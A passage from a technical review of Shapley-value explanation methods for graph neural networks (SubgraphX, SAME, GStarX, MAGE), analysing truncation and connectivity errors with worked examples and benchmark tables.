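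The comparison with the simpler scoring rule is useful because both methods search for subgraphs in the same way. It suggests that testing a subgraph with different sets of neighbours helps to find nodes that matter. The comparison with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer is less even because the fidelity test sets node features to zero, as SubgraphX does when calculating its scores. Those two methods also select edges, which Yuan and colleagues had to convert into nodes for the test.

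High fidelity is also possible without accurate Shapley values. The fidelity of a subgraph $H$ on one graph is $\Delta_H(N \setminus H)$, its contribution when every other node is unmasked. The truncated score includes this coalition only if the whole graph lies within $L$ hops of $H$. The results therefore suggest that contributions measured with distant nodes masked were good predictors of contributions with those nodes present. But the networks had three layers and the molecules in the two datasets averaged only 18 and 24 atoms, so the truncation may often have excluded few atoms.

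### SAME: explanations in several pieces

A single connected subgraph is a poor explanation if two important groups of atoms lie at opposite ends of a molecule. It can include both only by including the atoms between them, and a size limit may rule that out. *SAME* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2023), short for Structure-Aware Shapley-based Multipiece Explanation, introduces a method that can select several separate pieces.

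SAME uses two tree searches, and both build explanations up instead of cutting the graph down:

1. The initialization phase looks for important connected pieces. It starts from a single node and repeatedly adds a neighbouring node until the piece reaches a maximum size, which Ye and colleagues set between two and five nodes depending on the dataset. It scores every piece that it considers along the way.
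2. The exploration phase takes the seven pieces with the highest scores and searches for the best combination. The pieces do not have to touch each other. SAME scores each combination as a single player and returns the best explanation that it finds.

SAME scores a subgraph with the truncated Shapley value from SubgraphX, with the number of hops as a parameter $k$. It again estimates this value from sampled coalitions and sets the features of all masked nodes to zero. Ye and colleagues write the network's output as $f$ without specifying whether it is a probability or a logit, which affects the scores.

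Scoring several pieces together can recover an interaction that the truncation would miss. Suppose two groups, A and B, are more than $k$ hops apart and raise the output from 0 to 5 only when both are present. If the exploration phase combines A and B into one player, the score includes their full joint effect. However, the initialization phase scores each group with the other masked, so both receive zero. Seven other pieces with small positive scores would be enough to exclude A and B from the exploration phase, and SAME would never score them together.

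Ye and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the explanation found after a given number of search steps can fall short of the best one. The proof assumes that similar subgraphs have similar scores. The bound takes the scoring function as given, so it does not limit the error from the truncation.

Ye and colleagues compared SAME with six other methods on three-layer graph convolutional networks. The table gives average fidelity at sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.8 and the time per explanation. It includes SubgraphX and GStarX because one or the other was the strongest competitor on every dataset. Graph-SST5 is a five-class version of the sentence dataset.

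| Dataset | Fidelity: SubgraphX | Fidelity: GStarX | Fidelity: SAME | Seconds: SubgraphX | Seconds: SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.433 | 0.117 | 0.489 | 26.7 | 7.9 |
| MUTAG | 0.379 | 0.656 | 0.702 | 151.8 | 5.7 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.262 | 0.183 | 0.373 | 36.5 | 6.1 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.283 | 0.186 | 0.393 | 71.3 | 8.8 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.493 | 0.476 | 0.549 | 85.5 | 8.2 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.181 | – | 0.214 | 162.8 | 14.1 |

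SAME had the highest fidelity on all six datasets and was between 3 and 27 times faster than SubgraphX. Its lead over GStarX on MUTAG is uncertain because the difference of 0.046 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. SAME did less well on the opposite test, which keeps only the nodes in the explanation. On each dataset, at least one other method preserved the prediction better.

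Some of SAME's improvement over SubgraphX may come from its freedom to select scattered nodes. Ye and colleagues report that single-node pieces could give the best fidelity on most of their datasets. On 30 graphs from Graph-SST5, single-node pieces reached a fidelity of 0.39, and pieces of up to five nodes reached 0.36. The researchers still allowed larger pieces on every dataset because they considered explanations made of scattered single nodes hard to understand. The improvement over SubgraphX therefore does not show that SAME's scores are closer to the true Shapley values, and both methods use the same truncation.

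### What the truncation leaves out

L-Shapley, the older method by Chen and colleagues, applies this truncation to single nodes. For a distance of $r$ hops, Muschalik and colleagues give its formula as

$$\phi_r(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i^{(r)}|} \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq \mathcal{N}_i^{(r)} \\ i \in T}} \binom{|\mathcal{N}_i^{(r)}|-1}{|T|-1}^{-1} \big[\nu(T) - \nu(T \setminus \{i\})\big].$$

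This is the ordinary Shapley formula for a smaller game whose players are the nodes within $r$ hops of $i$. With $r = L$, it equals the truncated SubgraphX score for a candidate containing only node $i$.

The Möbius interactions show exactly what the smaller game loses. The interaction of a set depends only on the outputs for its subsets, so a set within $r$ hops of $i$ has the same interaction in both games. A set that contains a more distant node does not exist in the smaller game. Applying $\phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S)/|S|$ to both games and subtracting gives the truncation error:

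$$\phi(i) - \phi_r(i) = \sum_{\substack{S \ni i \\ S \not\subseteq \mathcal{N}_i^{(r)}}} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The sum covers every set that contains $i$ and reaches beyond $r$ hops. The error can be positive, negative, or zero if the terms cancel.

For a larger candidate $H$, all of its nodes join the coalition together and count as one player. An interaction between some nodes of $H$ and some other nodes is then shared equally between $H$ and each of the others, which gives

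$$\phi(H) - \phi_L(H) = \sum_{\substack{S \cap H \neq \emptyset \\ S \not\subseteq H \cup R}} \frac{m(S)}{|S \setminus H| + 1}.$$

With a linear readout, every term in this sum comes from the embeddings of nodes outside $H$. The receptive field of a node inside $H$ lies entirely within $L$ hops of $H$, so the truncation keeps every interaction in that node's embedding. But nodes outside $H$ also receive messages from it, and their embeddings can combine information from $H$ with information from nodes up to $L$ hops further away.

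Yuan and colleagues overlook these embeddings when they argue for the truncation. In the six-atom chain with a two-layer GNN, 16 of the permitted sets contain atom 1, and a two-hop truncation keeps only 4. An atom in the middle of a long chain belongs to 48 permitted sets, and the truncation keeps 16. The size of the error depends on how strong the missing interactions are, which these counts don't measure.

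SubgraphX and SAME therefore need a stronger assumption than the one Muschalik and colleagues attribute to them, which is that interactions outside the receptive fields are negligible. To guarantee correct scores for all single nodes with an $L$-hop truncation, all members of every interacting set must lie within $L$ hops of each other, whereas a receptive field can contain nodes $2L$ hops apart.

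### A three-node example

The smallest example is a path of three nodes, 1–2–3, with a one-layer GNN and a linear readout. Each node's feature is 1 when it is unmasked and 0 when it is masked. The embedding of node $i$ is

$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} x_j - 1\Big),$$

where ReLU is a common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of the three embeddings.

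Nodes 1 and 3 have only one neighbour each, so the sum inside their ReLU is never greater than 0, and their embeddings are always 0. Node 2 has two neighbours, so its embedding is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ if nodes 1 and 3 are both unmasked, and 0 otherwise. The network therefore outputs 1 when nodes 1 and 3 are both unmasked, and 0 otherwise. The only non-zero Möbius interaction is $m(\{1,3\}) = 1$, which the Shapley value splits equally between the two nodes.

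| Node | Players in the 1-hop truncation | Exact Shapley value | 1-hop truncated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The truncation masks node 3 when scoring node 1, and node 1 when scoring node 3. Neither node can then change the output, so all three truncated values are zero. An explanation based on these values would credit no node for the output of 1, although nodes 1 and 3 produced it together. This interaction is consistent with the theorem about linear readouts because it lies inside the receptive field of node 2.

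Leaving distant nodes permanently unmasked would not solve the problem. Node 1 would then raise the output from 0 to 1 every time it joined, because node 3 would always be present. Node 3 would do the same, because node 1 would always be present when node 3 was scored. Each would receive a value of 1, so the total would be twice the output.

SubgraphX avoids the error here if it considers larger candidates. For the candidate {1, 2}, node 3 is one hop away and remains a player. The candidate adds 0 if it joins before node 3 and 1 if it joins afterwards, so its truncated score is 1/2, which is correct. But larger candidates do not always avoid the error. In the six-atom chain with two layers, the candidate {1, 2, 3} has atoms 4 and 5 in its neighbourhood but not atom 6. Its score therefore leaves out any interaction between atoms 2 and 6, whose features can combine in the embedding of atom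 4.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley axioms no longer hold under the approximation they take from SubgraphX. In the three-node example, efficiency fails because the truncated values add up to 0 instead of 1. Symmetry can also fail. Suppose that each node adds its own feature to those of its neighbours and subtracts 2 before applying the ReLU. The output is now 1 only if all three nodes are unmasked, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The one-hop truncation gives node 2 the correct value because both other nodes are its neighbours, but it still gives nodes 1 and 3 a value of 0. The three nodes have identical roles in the game but receive different scores because of their positions in the graph. The dummy axiom still holds, since a node that never changes the output in the full game cannot change it in a smaller one.

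### Why 2L hops are enough for a linear readout

With a linear readout, doubling the distance eliminates the error. Muschalik and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their theorem and the error formula above.

Take any set $S$ that contains node $i$ and has a non-zero interaction. Their Proposition 3.6 implies that some node $k$ has all of $S$ in its receptive field. For any other node $j$ in $S$, one can walk from $i$ to $k$ and then from $k$ to $j$, so

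$$d(i,j) \le d(i,k) + d(k,j) \le L + L = 2L.$$

Every interacting set that contains $i$ therefore lies within $2L$ hops of it. If the truncation distance is $r = 2L$, no terms remain in the error formula, so $\phi_{2L}(i) = \phi(i)$. The same argument covers a larger candidate $H$ if it starts from any node in both $S$ and $H$. No shorter distance works for every network, since in the three-node example $L$ is 1 and the two interacting nodes are exactly two hops apart.

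The derivation assumes an undirected graph, in which the distance from $i$ to $k$ equals the distance from $k$ to $i$. If the edges in the example carried messages only from node 1 to node 2 and from node 3 to node 2, the interaction would still exist. But no directed path would connect nodes 1 and 3, so a truncation that followed edge directions would omit it. Ignoring edge directions when counting hops fixes this.

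The derivation also shows that Muschalik and colleagues' remark that L-Shapley needs every node is too strict when the readout is linear. They argue that the relevant interactions may also appear in the neighbourhoods of other nodes, which explains why $L$ hops are too few. But with a linear readout, those neighbourhoods extend no more than $2L$ hops from the node being explained. In the six-atom chain with two layers, L-Shapley with a distance of four hops is exact for atom 1 even though it leaves out atom 6.

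The remark is correct for graphs whose nodes are all within $2L$ hops of each other, because the truncation then includes all players. It is also correct as a general guarantee for non-linear readouts, which can create interactions between nodes at any distance.

For a linear readout, GraphSHAP-IQ is more efficient than the $2L$-hop truncation, even where the truncation is exact. With a two-layer network and a chain of 30 atoms, the four-hop neighbourhood of an atom contains at most nine atoms. Calculating exact values for all 30 atoms takes 5,888 different model runs with the truncation and 432 with GraphSHAP-IQ. The difference arises because GraphSHAP-IQ skips the many sets of atoms that lie within $2L$ hops of an atom but do not fit into any single receptive field.

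Some applications use the $L$-hop score where neither distance guarantees a correct result. *Deep Learning Based Concurrency Bug Detection and Localization* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a GNN to detect bugs that arise when a program's threads use shared data without proper coordination, then uses SubgraphX to locate the faulty code. The network averages the node embeddings and passes the result through a multilayer perceptron (a small network with non-linear steps) and a softmax. This readout can create interactions between statements anywhere in the program, including statements that the score leaves out.

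SubgraphX still helped locate bugs. On Big-Vul, a dataset of faulty C and C++ code, the nodes it selected overlapped with the faulty ones by 14.5% on average, compared with 9.9% for the best alternative. On the SARD dataset, the figures were 12.6% and 7.6%. The alternatives also used different networks to detect the bugs, so Feng and colleagues' comparison does not show whether the truncation made the results worse.

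### Why L hops are correct for node predictions

For a prediction about a single node, the $L$-hop rule is correct if one counts the hops from that node, because all nodes further away are dummy players. In SubgraphX, Yuan and colleagues therefore start the search from the nodes within $L$ hops of the target instead of the complete graph, and they never mask the target. For a prediction about whether two nodes share an edge, they start from the combined neighbourhoods of both.

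The scoring step, however, counts hops from the candidate subgraph. This makes no difference if the candidate contains the target, because every node that can affect the prediction is within $L$ hops of the candidate. If the candidate excludes the target, the same error can occur. Suppose the network in the three-node example predicts only the value of node 2, which depends on nodes 1 and 3 together. A one-hop truncation around the candidate {1} masks node 3 and gives a score of 0, although the correct value is again 1/2. For node predictions, therefore, either the candidates must include the target or the players must be chosen by their distance from the target.

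## GStarX and the Myerson-Taylor index: crediting only connected nodes

GStarX and the Myerson-Taylor index use the graph to change the values of coalitions, whereas SubgraphX and SAME use it to decide which nodes to leave out of a calculation. If a coalition splits into two disconnected pieces, GStarX and the Myerson-Taylor index count the value of each piece separately and give no credit for a joint effect. They set no limit based on the number of layers, so the criticism by Muschalik and colleagues applies only partly to them.

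### The graph-restricted game

The economist Roger Myerson introduced this idea in 1977. His reasoning, according to *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020), was that players without a connection should not be able to cooperate. For a game with $\nu(\emptyset) = 0$, the graph-restricted game is

$$\nu_G(T) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{C}(T)} \nu(R),$$

where $\mathcal{C}(T)$ contains the connected pieces of $T$, using only edges between members of $T$. A connected coalition keeps its original value, and a disconnected one is worth the sum of its pieces. The Myerson value $\psi(i)$ is the Shapley value of node $i$ in this new game.

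*Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) explains that one of the Myerson value's defining axioms requires the players in each connected component to share that component's entire payoff. A molecule is normally a single component, so the Myerson values of its atoms add up to the full output, just as Shapley values do. Another axiom, fairness, requires that removing an edge change the values of its two endpoints by the same amount.

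*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) points out that using the Myerson value amounts to assuming that disconnected sets of features have additive effects on the prediction.

The restriction also saves computation, because the network only has to run on connected coalitions. In the six-atom chain, 21 of the 63 non-empty coalitions are connected. In a chain of 30 atoms, only 465 out of about a billion are. Branches and rings increase the number of connected coalitions considerably.

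The condition $\nu(\emptyset) = 0$ is necessary because a network's output usually contains a constant. If it stays in $\nu$, the restricted game counts it once for every connected piece of a coalition. In a graph without rings, a constant $c$ changes the Myerson value of a node with $k$ neighbours by $c(1 - k/2)$. When $c$ is positive, atoms at the ends of a molecule get more credit and atoms at branching points get less, regardless of what the network has learned.

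### Where a distant interaction goes

Möbius interactions show how the Myerson value differs from the Shapley value. In a graph without rings, exactly one path joins any two nodes. The restricted game therefore credits the interaction of a set $S$ only when the coalition also contains every node on the paths between the members of $S$. If $S^*$ is the set $S$ together with those connecting nodes, then

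$$\psi(i) = \sum_{S\,:\,i \in S^*} \frac{m(S)}{|S^*|}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The Myerson value thus shares the interaction among the nodes that produce it and all the nodes between them. Two nodes $d$ hops apart each receive $1/(d+1)$ of their interaction instead of one half, so neighbours still receive half each. In the six-atom chain, atoms 1 and 5 each receive a fifth of their interaction, and atoms 2, 3 and 4 receive the rest.

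The shares change in a ring, where more than one path connects any two atoms. If two opposite atoms of a benzene ring interact, either side of the ring can connect them. Those two atoms each receive a third of the interaction, and the other four each receive a twelfth.

### Masking a node or deleting it

In the three-node path from the previous section, the network outputs 1 when nodes 1 and 3 are both unmasked, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. In the restricted game, the coalition {1, 3} is disconnected, so it is worth $\nu(\{1\}) + \nu(\{3\}) = 0$. Only the full coalition is worth 1, so each node has a Myerson value of 1/3, even node 2, whose features never affect the output.

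*GStarX* defends this kind of result with a graph of the same shape. Without node 2, nodes 1 and 3 are two independent graphs, so their interaction should count only when node 2 is present. The paper makes the same argument about a film review that contains the phrases "good-natured" and "not a bad way to spend an hour". In the graph of this sentence, "not" and "good" are connected only through "bad". The Shapley value of "good" includes the coalition of "not" and "good", which lowers the word's positive score. A value based on the graph's connections excludes this coalition.

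The objection is that a masked node still passes on messages, so node 2 passes them on in every coalition. The network outputs 1 for the coalition {1, 3}, but the restricted game replaces that output with 0. Likewise, "not" and "good" are both close enough to "bad" to affect its embedding after a single layer. If a network's output depends on the two words together, a faithful explanation should include that dependence, even if a human reader would parse the sentence differently.

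However, both methods define a coalition's value by deleting the absent nodes and their edges. Deleting node 2 from the path stops nodes 1 and 3 from exchanging information, so the network outputs 0. Even the ordinary Shapley values are then 1/3 each. The defence is therefore correct for deletion, and the objection is correct for masking. Masking measures the importance of a node's features, while deletion measures the importance of its presence in the graph. Muschalik and colleagues note that different ways of removing nodes may emphasise different aspects of a GNN.

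The connectivity restriction causes no error when nodes outside the coalition are deleted and the readout is sum pooling followed by one linear layer. The logit is then a constant plus a sum of contributions from the remaining nodes. Separate pieces of a graph cannot exchange messages, so once the constant is subtracted, the value of a disconnected coalition is exactly the sum of the values of its pieces. Therefore $\nu_G = \nu$, and the Myerson and Shapley values are equal for any number of layers and any weights.

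Mean pooling breaks this equality, although it counts as linear under masking. After deletion, the network divides by the number of remaining nodes, which differs between a coalition and its pieces. For example, if two isolated atoms each give an output of 1, their mean is 1, but their value in the restricted game is 2. Max pooling and softmax also break the equality.

### The Hamiache-Navarro value

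GStarX scores nodes with a rule that the game theorists Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro published in 2020. It starts from the surplus that a connected coalition $S$ produces with a neighbouring node $j$:

$$p(j, S) = \nu(S \cup \{j\}) - \nu(S) - \nu(\{j\}).$$

The rule then constructs an associated game, in which every connected coalition receives a fraction $\tau$ of its surplus with each neighbour:

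$$\nu^*(S) = \begin{cases} \nu(S) + \tau \displaystyle\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(S)} p(j, S) & \text{if } S \text{ is connected},\\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_{R \in \mathcal{C}(S)} \nu^*(R) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(S)$ contains the nodes outside $S$ that share an edge with a node in $S$. Applying the same step to $\nu^*$ gives a second associated game, and so on. If $\tau$ is small enough, these games converge to a limit $\tilde\nu$ that does not depend on $\tau$. The Hamiache-Navarro value of node $i$ is $\tilde\nu(\{i\})$, the worth of $i$ alone in the limit game.

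The three-node path shows how the surplus spreads. The table uses the masked outputs and $\tau = 0.1$.

| Round | Node 1 or node 3 | Node 2 | {1, 2} or {2, 3} | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the first round, each connected pair receives a tenth of the surplus that it would produce with the third node. In the second round, the single nodes receive part of the pairs' new value. Node 2 belongs to both pairs, so it gains twice as much as node 1 or node 3. Its final score, the Hamiache-Navarro value, is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for each of the other nodes. The Myerson value gives node 2 a third of the credit, and the Shapley value with masking gives it none.

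The Hamiache-Navarro value is an alternative to the Shapley value, not an estimate of it. The two are equal on a complete graph but generally differ on a sparse one. They can differ even when the restricted game equals the original one. With deletion, the three nodes each have a Shapley value of 1/3, but their Hamiache-Navarro values are still 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A difference between a GStarX score and the exact Shapley value is therefore not necessarily an error.

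*GStarX* compares the procedure to message passing, since both repeatedly collect something from neighbours. But a GNN stops after $L$ layers, while the associated games continue until they converge, so surplus can spread across a whole component.

### How GStarX calculates its scores

The value of a coalition in GStarX is

$$\nu(S) = p(G[S]) - \bar p,$$

where $G[S]$ is the graph that remains after one deletes all nodes outside $S$, $p$ is the probability of the class predicted for the complete graph, and $\bar p$ is the average of this probability over the dataset. Softmax makes the readout non-linear here, whatever the pooling function.

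For graphs of up to ten nodes, GStarX evaluates every coalition. For larger graphs, it samples subgraphs of at most ten nodes, taking as many samples as the graph has nodes. It calculates Hamiache-Navarro values within each sample and averages each node's values across samples. A ten-node sample has 1,024 coalitions, so a 30-atom molecule, with 30 samples, requires around 30,000 runs of the network.

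Sampling restricts GStarX more than its theory does. When GStarX scores a graph of more than ten nodes, it never uses the network's output for a coalition larger than ten. Two nodes can share a surplus only if a sample contains both of them and a path between them, so nodes ten or more hops apart cannot share one. The scores also cannot reflect an effect that requires 15 atoms. This limit comes from the computing budget and does not depend on how many layers the network has.

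GStarX selects the highest-scoring nodes until the explanation reaches the desired size. Unlike SubgraphX, it can select nodes that are not connected to each other. In one MUTAG molecule, it selected only the oxygen atoms of the NO₂ groups. The network gave a higher probability to these atoms alone than to the complete NO₂ groups, which suggests that it had learned to recognise oxygen instead of the whole group.

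### GStarX compared with SubgraphX

The GStarX paper compares its method with five others on six datasets. It combines the two fidelity tests, one that removes the selected nodes and one that keeps only those nodes, into a single score called H-Fidelity. This score adjusts for the size of the explanation and ranges from 0 to 1. An explanation scores 0.5 if neither test changes the prediction. The table gives each method's best result across eight levels of sparsity.

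| Dataset | SubgraphX | GStarX |
|---|---|---|
| BA2Motifs | 0.605 | 0.582 |
| BACE | 0.552 | 0.593 |
| BBBP | 0.561 | 0.523 |
| GraphSST2 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| MUTAG | 0.525 | 0.617 |
| Twitter | 0.549 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.557 | 0.573 |

GStarX had the higher score on four datasets and SubgraphX on two. The average difference was small, and on GraphSST2 the methods were practically equal. The largest gap, on MUTAG, came from a test set of only 20 molecules. GStarX was faster, taking 31 seconds per graph on 50 BBBP molecules, while SubgraphX took 76.

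These differences are hard to attribute to how the methods score nodes, because SubgraphX must return one connected subgraph while GStarX can select scattered nodes. GraphSVX also scores single nodes, so comparing it with GStarX avoids this problem, and GStarX had higher H-Fidelity on five of the six datasets. But GraphSVX also differs in how it removes nodes and estimates their scores, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the connectivity restriction either.

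### The Myerson-Taylor index

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, extend the Myerson value from single nodes to groups. Their method, MAGE, uses the second-order version, which scores nodes and pairs of nodes. For a single node, the Myerson-Taylor index is the effect of that node alone, $\nu_G(\{i\}) - \nu_G(\emptyset)$. For a pair, it is a weighted average of the surplus that the two nodes create when they join a coalition:

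$$\Psi(i,j) = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \delta_{ij}(T),$$

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = \nu_G(T \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu_G(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu_G(T \cup \{j\}) + \nu_G(T).$$

If $m_G$ denotes the Möbius interactions of the restricted game, this is equivalent to

$$\Psi(i,j) = \sum_{S \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{m_G(S)}{\binom{|S|}{2}}.$$

The Myerson-Taylor index divides each connected set's interaction equally among all the pairs in the set, and disconnected sets have no interaction. In the three-node path, the full set has an interaction of 1 and contains three pairs, so each pair receives 1/3. With the ordinary game and masking, the corresponding Shapley-Taylor index gives the whole interaction to the pair {1, 3}.

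MAGE estimates the index from 200 random orderings of the nodes. For each ordering and each pair, $T$ consists of the nodes that come before both members of the pair. The algorithm finds the connected pieces of each coalition, runs the network on each piece and adds up the outputs. It then averages $\delta_{ij}(T)$ over the orderings. The published pseudocode adds the raw outputs, so it counts any constant in them once per piece unless the user subtracts it first.

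Bui and colleagues prove that their index is the only one that satisfies five axioms:

- Linearity is the same axiom as for the Shapley value.
- The restricted null player axiom applies to a node that adds only its individual output whenever it completes a connected coalition. Such a node keeps that output and has no interactions.
- Coalitional fairness concerns a change in the value of one connected coalition. All groups of the same size within that coalition must gain or lose equally.
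- Interaction distribution prevents the interactions of larger sets from entering the scores of single nodes.
- Component efficiency requires that the scores within each connected component add up to its full output.

The second axiom already assumes that unconnected nodes have no joint effect, so the proof does not establish this. Suppose a game assigns zero to every connected coalition and any values to the disconnected ones. Every node is then a restricted null player and receives zero. Together with linearity, this implies that a network's outputs for disconnected coalitions cannot affect the index. The theorem therefore identifies the right index for someone who already accepts the connectivity restriction.

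### How MAGE finds several motifs

MAGE uses the index to find several important substructures, or motifs, such as two separate NO₂ groups. It adds up the node and pair scores within each candidate motif, weighting positive scores by $\theta$ and negative scores by $1 - \theta$. An integer-programming solver then searches for the non-overlapping connected motifs whose totals have the largest absolute values. The user limits the number of motifs and the total number of nodes.

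MAGE considers only positive effects when $\theta = 1$, but with $\theta = 0.5$ it can also find motifs that count against the prediction. Bui and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguishes a house-shaped motif from a three-by-three grid. They added a five-node ring, which resembles part of the house, to a graph containing a grid. MAGE identified the grid as evidence for the network's answer and the ring as evidence against it.

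MAGE needs fewer runs than methods that score every candidate separately, because it calculates the index once and then searches. On the Mutagenic dataset, a version of Mutagenicity with about 3,000 molecules, it used around 3,000 runs per molecule, compared with 27,000 for SAME, 28,000 for GStarX and 258,000 for SubgraphX. This advantage depends on the graph being sparse. On MNIST75SP, where each graph represents an image and has many edges, MAGE needed 128,000 runs and GStarX 72,000.

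### How well MAGE performs

Bui and colleagues mostly tested whether MAGE could recover motifs known to determine the correct label. For graphs with one motif, they used the F1 score, which measures the overlap between selected and correct nodes. For graphs that can have several, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI), which also measures whether a method separates the motifs correctly. A perfect result scores 1 on both, and a random one scores about 0 on AMI.

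| Dataset | Measure | SubgraphX | SAME | GStarX | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | F1 | 0.620 | 0.630 | 0.180 | 0.858 |
| BA-HouseGrid | F1 | 0.480 | 0.474 | 0.267 | 0.832 |
| SPMotif | F1 | 0.542 | 0.410 | 0.203 | 0.547 |
| MNIST75SP | F1 | 0.170 | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.634 |
| BA-HouseAndGrid | AMI | 0.494 | 0.497 | 0.203 | 0.998 |
| BA-HouseOrGrid | AMI | 0.526 | 0.606 | 0.130 | 0.998 |
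| Mutagenic | AMI | 0.595 | 0.480 | −0.018 | 1.000 |
| Benzene | AMI | 0.731 | 0.617 | 0.122 | 0.917 |

MAGE had the best score on all eight datasets, though its lead over SubgraphX on SPMotif was negligible. It did not always score best with other types of network. For example, on Benzene with a graph convolutional network, GradCAM, which uses the network's gradients, had an AMI of 0.669, compared with 0.584 for MAGE.

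These tests favour MAGE in some respects. Bui and colleagues set the number of nodes and motifs according to the correct answer, and MAGE is designed to return several motifs, while SubgraphX returns only one. Recovering a known motif also differs from explaining a network faithfully. An explanation naming only the oxygen atoms of an NO₂ group scores poorly, even if the network uses only the oxygen atoms. This may partly explain why GStarX did so badly here but not in its own fidelity tests.

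Sentences have no known correct explanation, so Bui and colleagues measured fidelity instead. They subtracted the drop caused by keeping only the selected words from the drop caused by removing them. On GraphSST2 with a graph convolutional network, MAGE scored 0.337, GStarX 0.273, SubgraphX 0.225 and SAME 0.216.

The most direct test of the connectivity restriction kept the MAGE search but replaced the Myerson-Taylor index with the Shapley-Taylor index. The F1 score fell from 0.858 to 0.709 on BA-2Motifs and from 0.832 to 0.636 on BA-HouseGrid. Restricting credit to connected nodes clearly helped find these motifs. But the Shapley-Taylor version also ran the network on disconnected graphs, which the network had not seen in training, so the outputs for those graphs may be unreliable. The improvement could come from avoiding such graphs, whether or not distant nodes interact.

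The difference also shrank when the index scored groups of up to three nodes. On BA-2Motifs, the Myerson-Taylor version reached 0.96 and the Shapley-Taylor version 0.92. The Shapley-Taylor version with triples thus did better than the Myerson-Taylor version with pairs, but it needed 343,000 runs instead of 7,000.

### Does the receptive-field criticism apply?

Neither paper adds a hop limit for graph predictions. *GStarX* limits the graph to the target's surroundings only for node predictions, where that is correct, and describes the use of $L$-hop subgraphs in SubgraphX and GraphSVX as a very limited way to account for structure. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that their index permits "unrestricted information sharing among nodes in a connected component", although a real GNN passes messages over only $L$ hops, and they leave this mismatch as an open question. This weakness is the opposite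 of the one that Muschalik and colleagues describe.

The more detailed comparison by Muschalik and colleagues does not identify a hop limit either. They say SAME's use of $k$-hop neighbourhoods is inaccurate for graph predictions, but describe GStarX only as using a different scoring function. They also write that the approach of Bui and colleagues does not reduce the complexity on their datasets because the graphs have no isolated components. This overlooks that a connected graph can have many disconnected coalitions. In the connected six-atom chain, for example, 42 of the 63 non-empty coalitions are disconnected.

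The two kinds of restriction cause different errors. Suppose the NO₂ groups A and B from the earlier two-player example are single nodes at the ends of a chain, with four carbon atoms between them. The network has two layers, so no node's receptive field contains both A and B, but its non-linear readout gives them an interaction of 2. The carbon atoms have no effect.

| Node | Exact Shapley value | 2-hop truncation | Myerson value |
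|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Each carbon atom | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The truncation loses the interaction. The Myerson value includes all of it but gives two thirds to carbon atoms that contributed nothing. The argument about the bridging node fails here even with deletion, because A and B interact in the readout and need no path between them. The criticism by Muschalik and colleagues is correct to the extent that a method based on connectivity treats the joint effect as zero in every coalition that lacks the full chain, which can be wrong when the readout is non-linear.

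If either group is enough for the prediction, the interaction is −1 and the misplaced credit becomes negative. A and B then each have a Myerson value of 5/6 instead of the correct 1/2, and each carbon atom receives −1/6. The carbon atoms would appear to count against mutagenicity, although they don't affect the network's prediction.

With a linear readout, the comparison depends on whether nodes are masked or deleted. Under masking, the connectivity restriction can give wrong scores even when all interactions lie within a receptive field, as on the three-node path. Under deletion, with sum pooling and the logit as the output, the Myerson value is exact, but an $L$-hop truncation can still fail. On the three-node path, the truncation gives each end node 0 instead of 1/3 because it scores each one with the other absent.

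## How the readout, the output scale and masking create distant interactions

A message-passing layer, however non-linear, cannot create an interaction between nodes that share no receptive field. Such an interaction can arise when the readout combines the embeddings, when softmax turns logits into probabilities, or when removing a node changes more than its features. Some networks also have components that carry information across the whole graph, so even their embeddings are not local.

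### Output networks with several layers

A path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, is enough to show the effect. The network has one layer, which adds each node's feature to those of its neighbours. A feature $x_i$ is 1 if the node is unmasked and 0 if it is masked. Sum pooling gives

$$s = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4,$$

because the end nodes each enter two embeddings and the middle nodes three. If $s$ were the output, the nodes would not interact at all, and their Shapley values would be 2, 3, 3 and 2.

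Now suppose that the output is $s^2/10$, where the squaring stands in for the non-linear steps of a multi-layer output network. Nodes 1 and 4 are three hops apart, so no receptive field contains both. The output is 0.4 with only node 1 unmasked, 0.4 with only node 4, and 1.6 with both. Their interaction is therefore

$$m(\{1,4\}) = 1.6 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0 = 0.8.$$

The output for the full graph is still 10, and the exact Shapley values are still 2, 3, 3 and 2. But the shortcuts, which would all have been exact for $s$, now give different results.

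| Node | Exact Shapley value | 1-hop truncation | 2-hop truncation | Myerson value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
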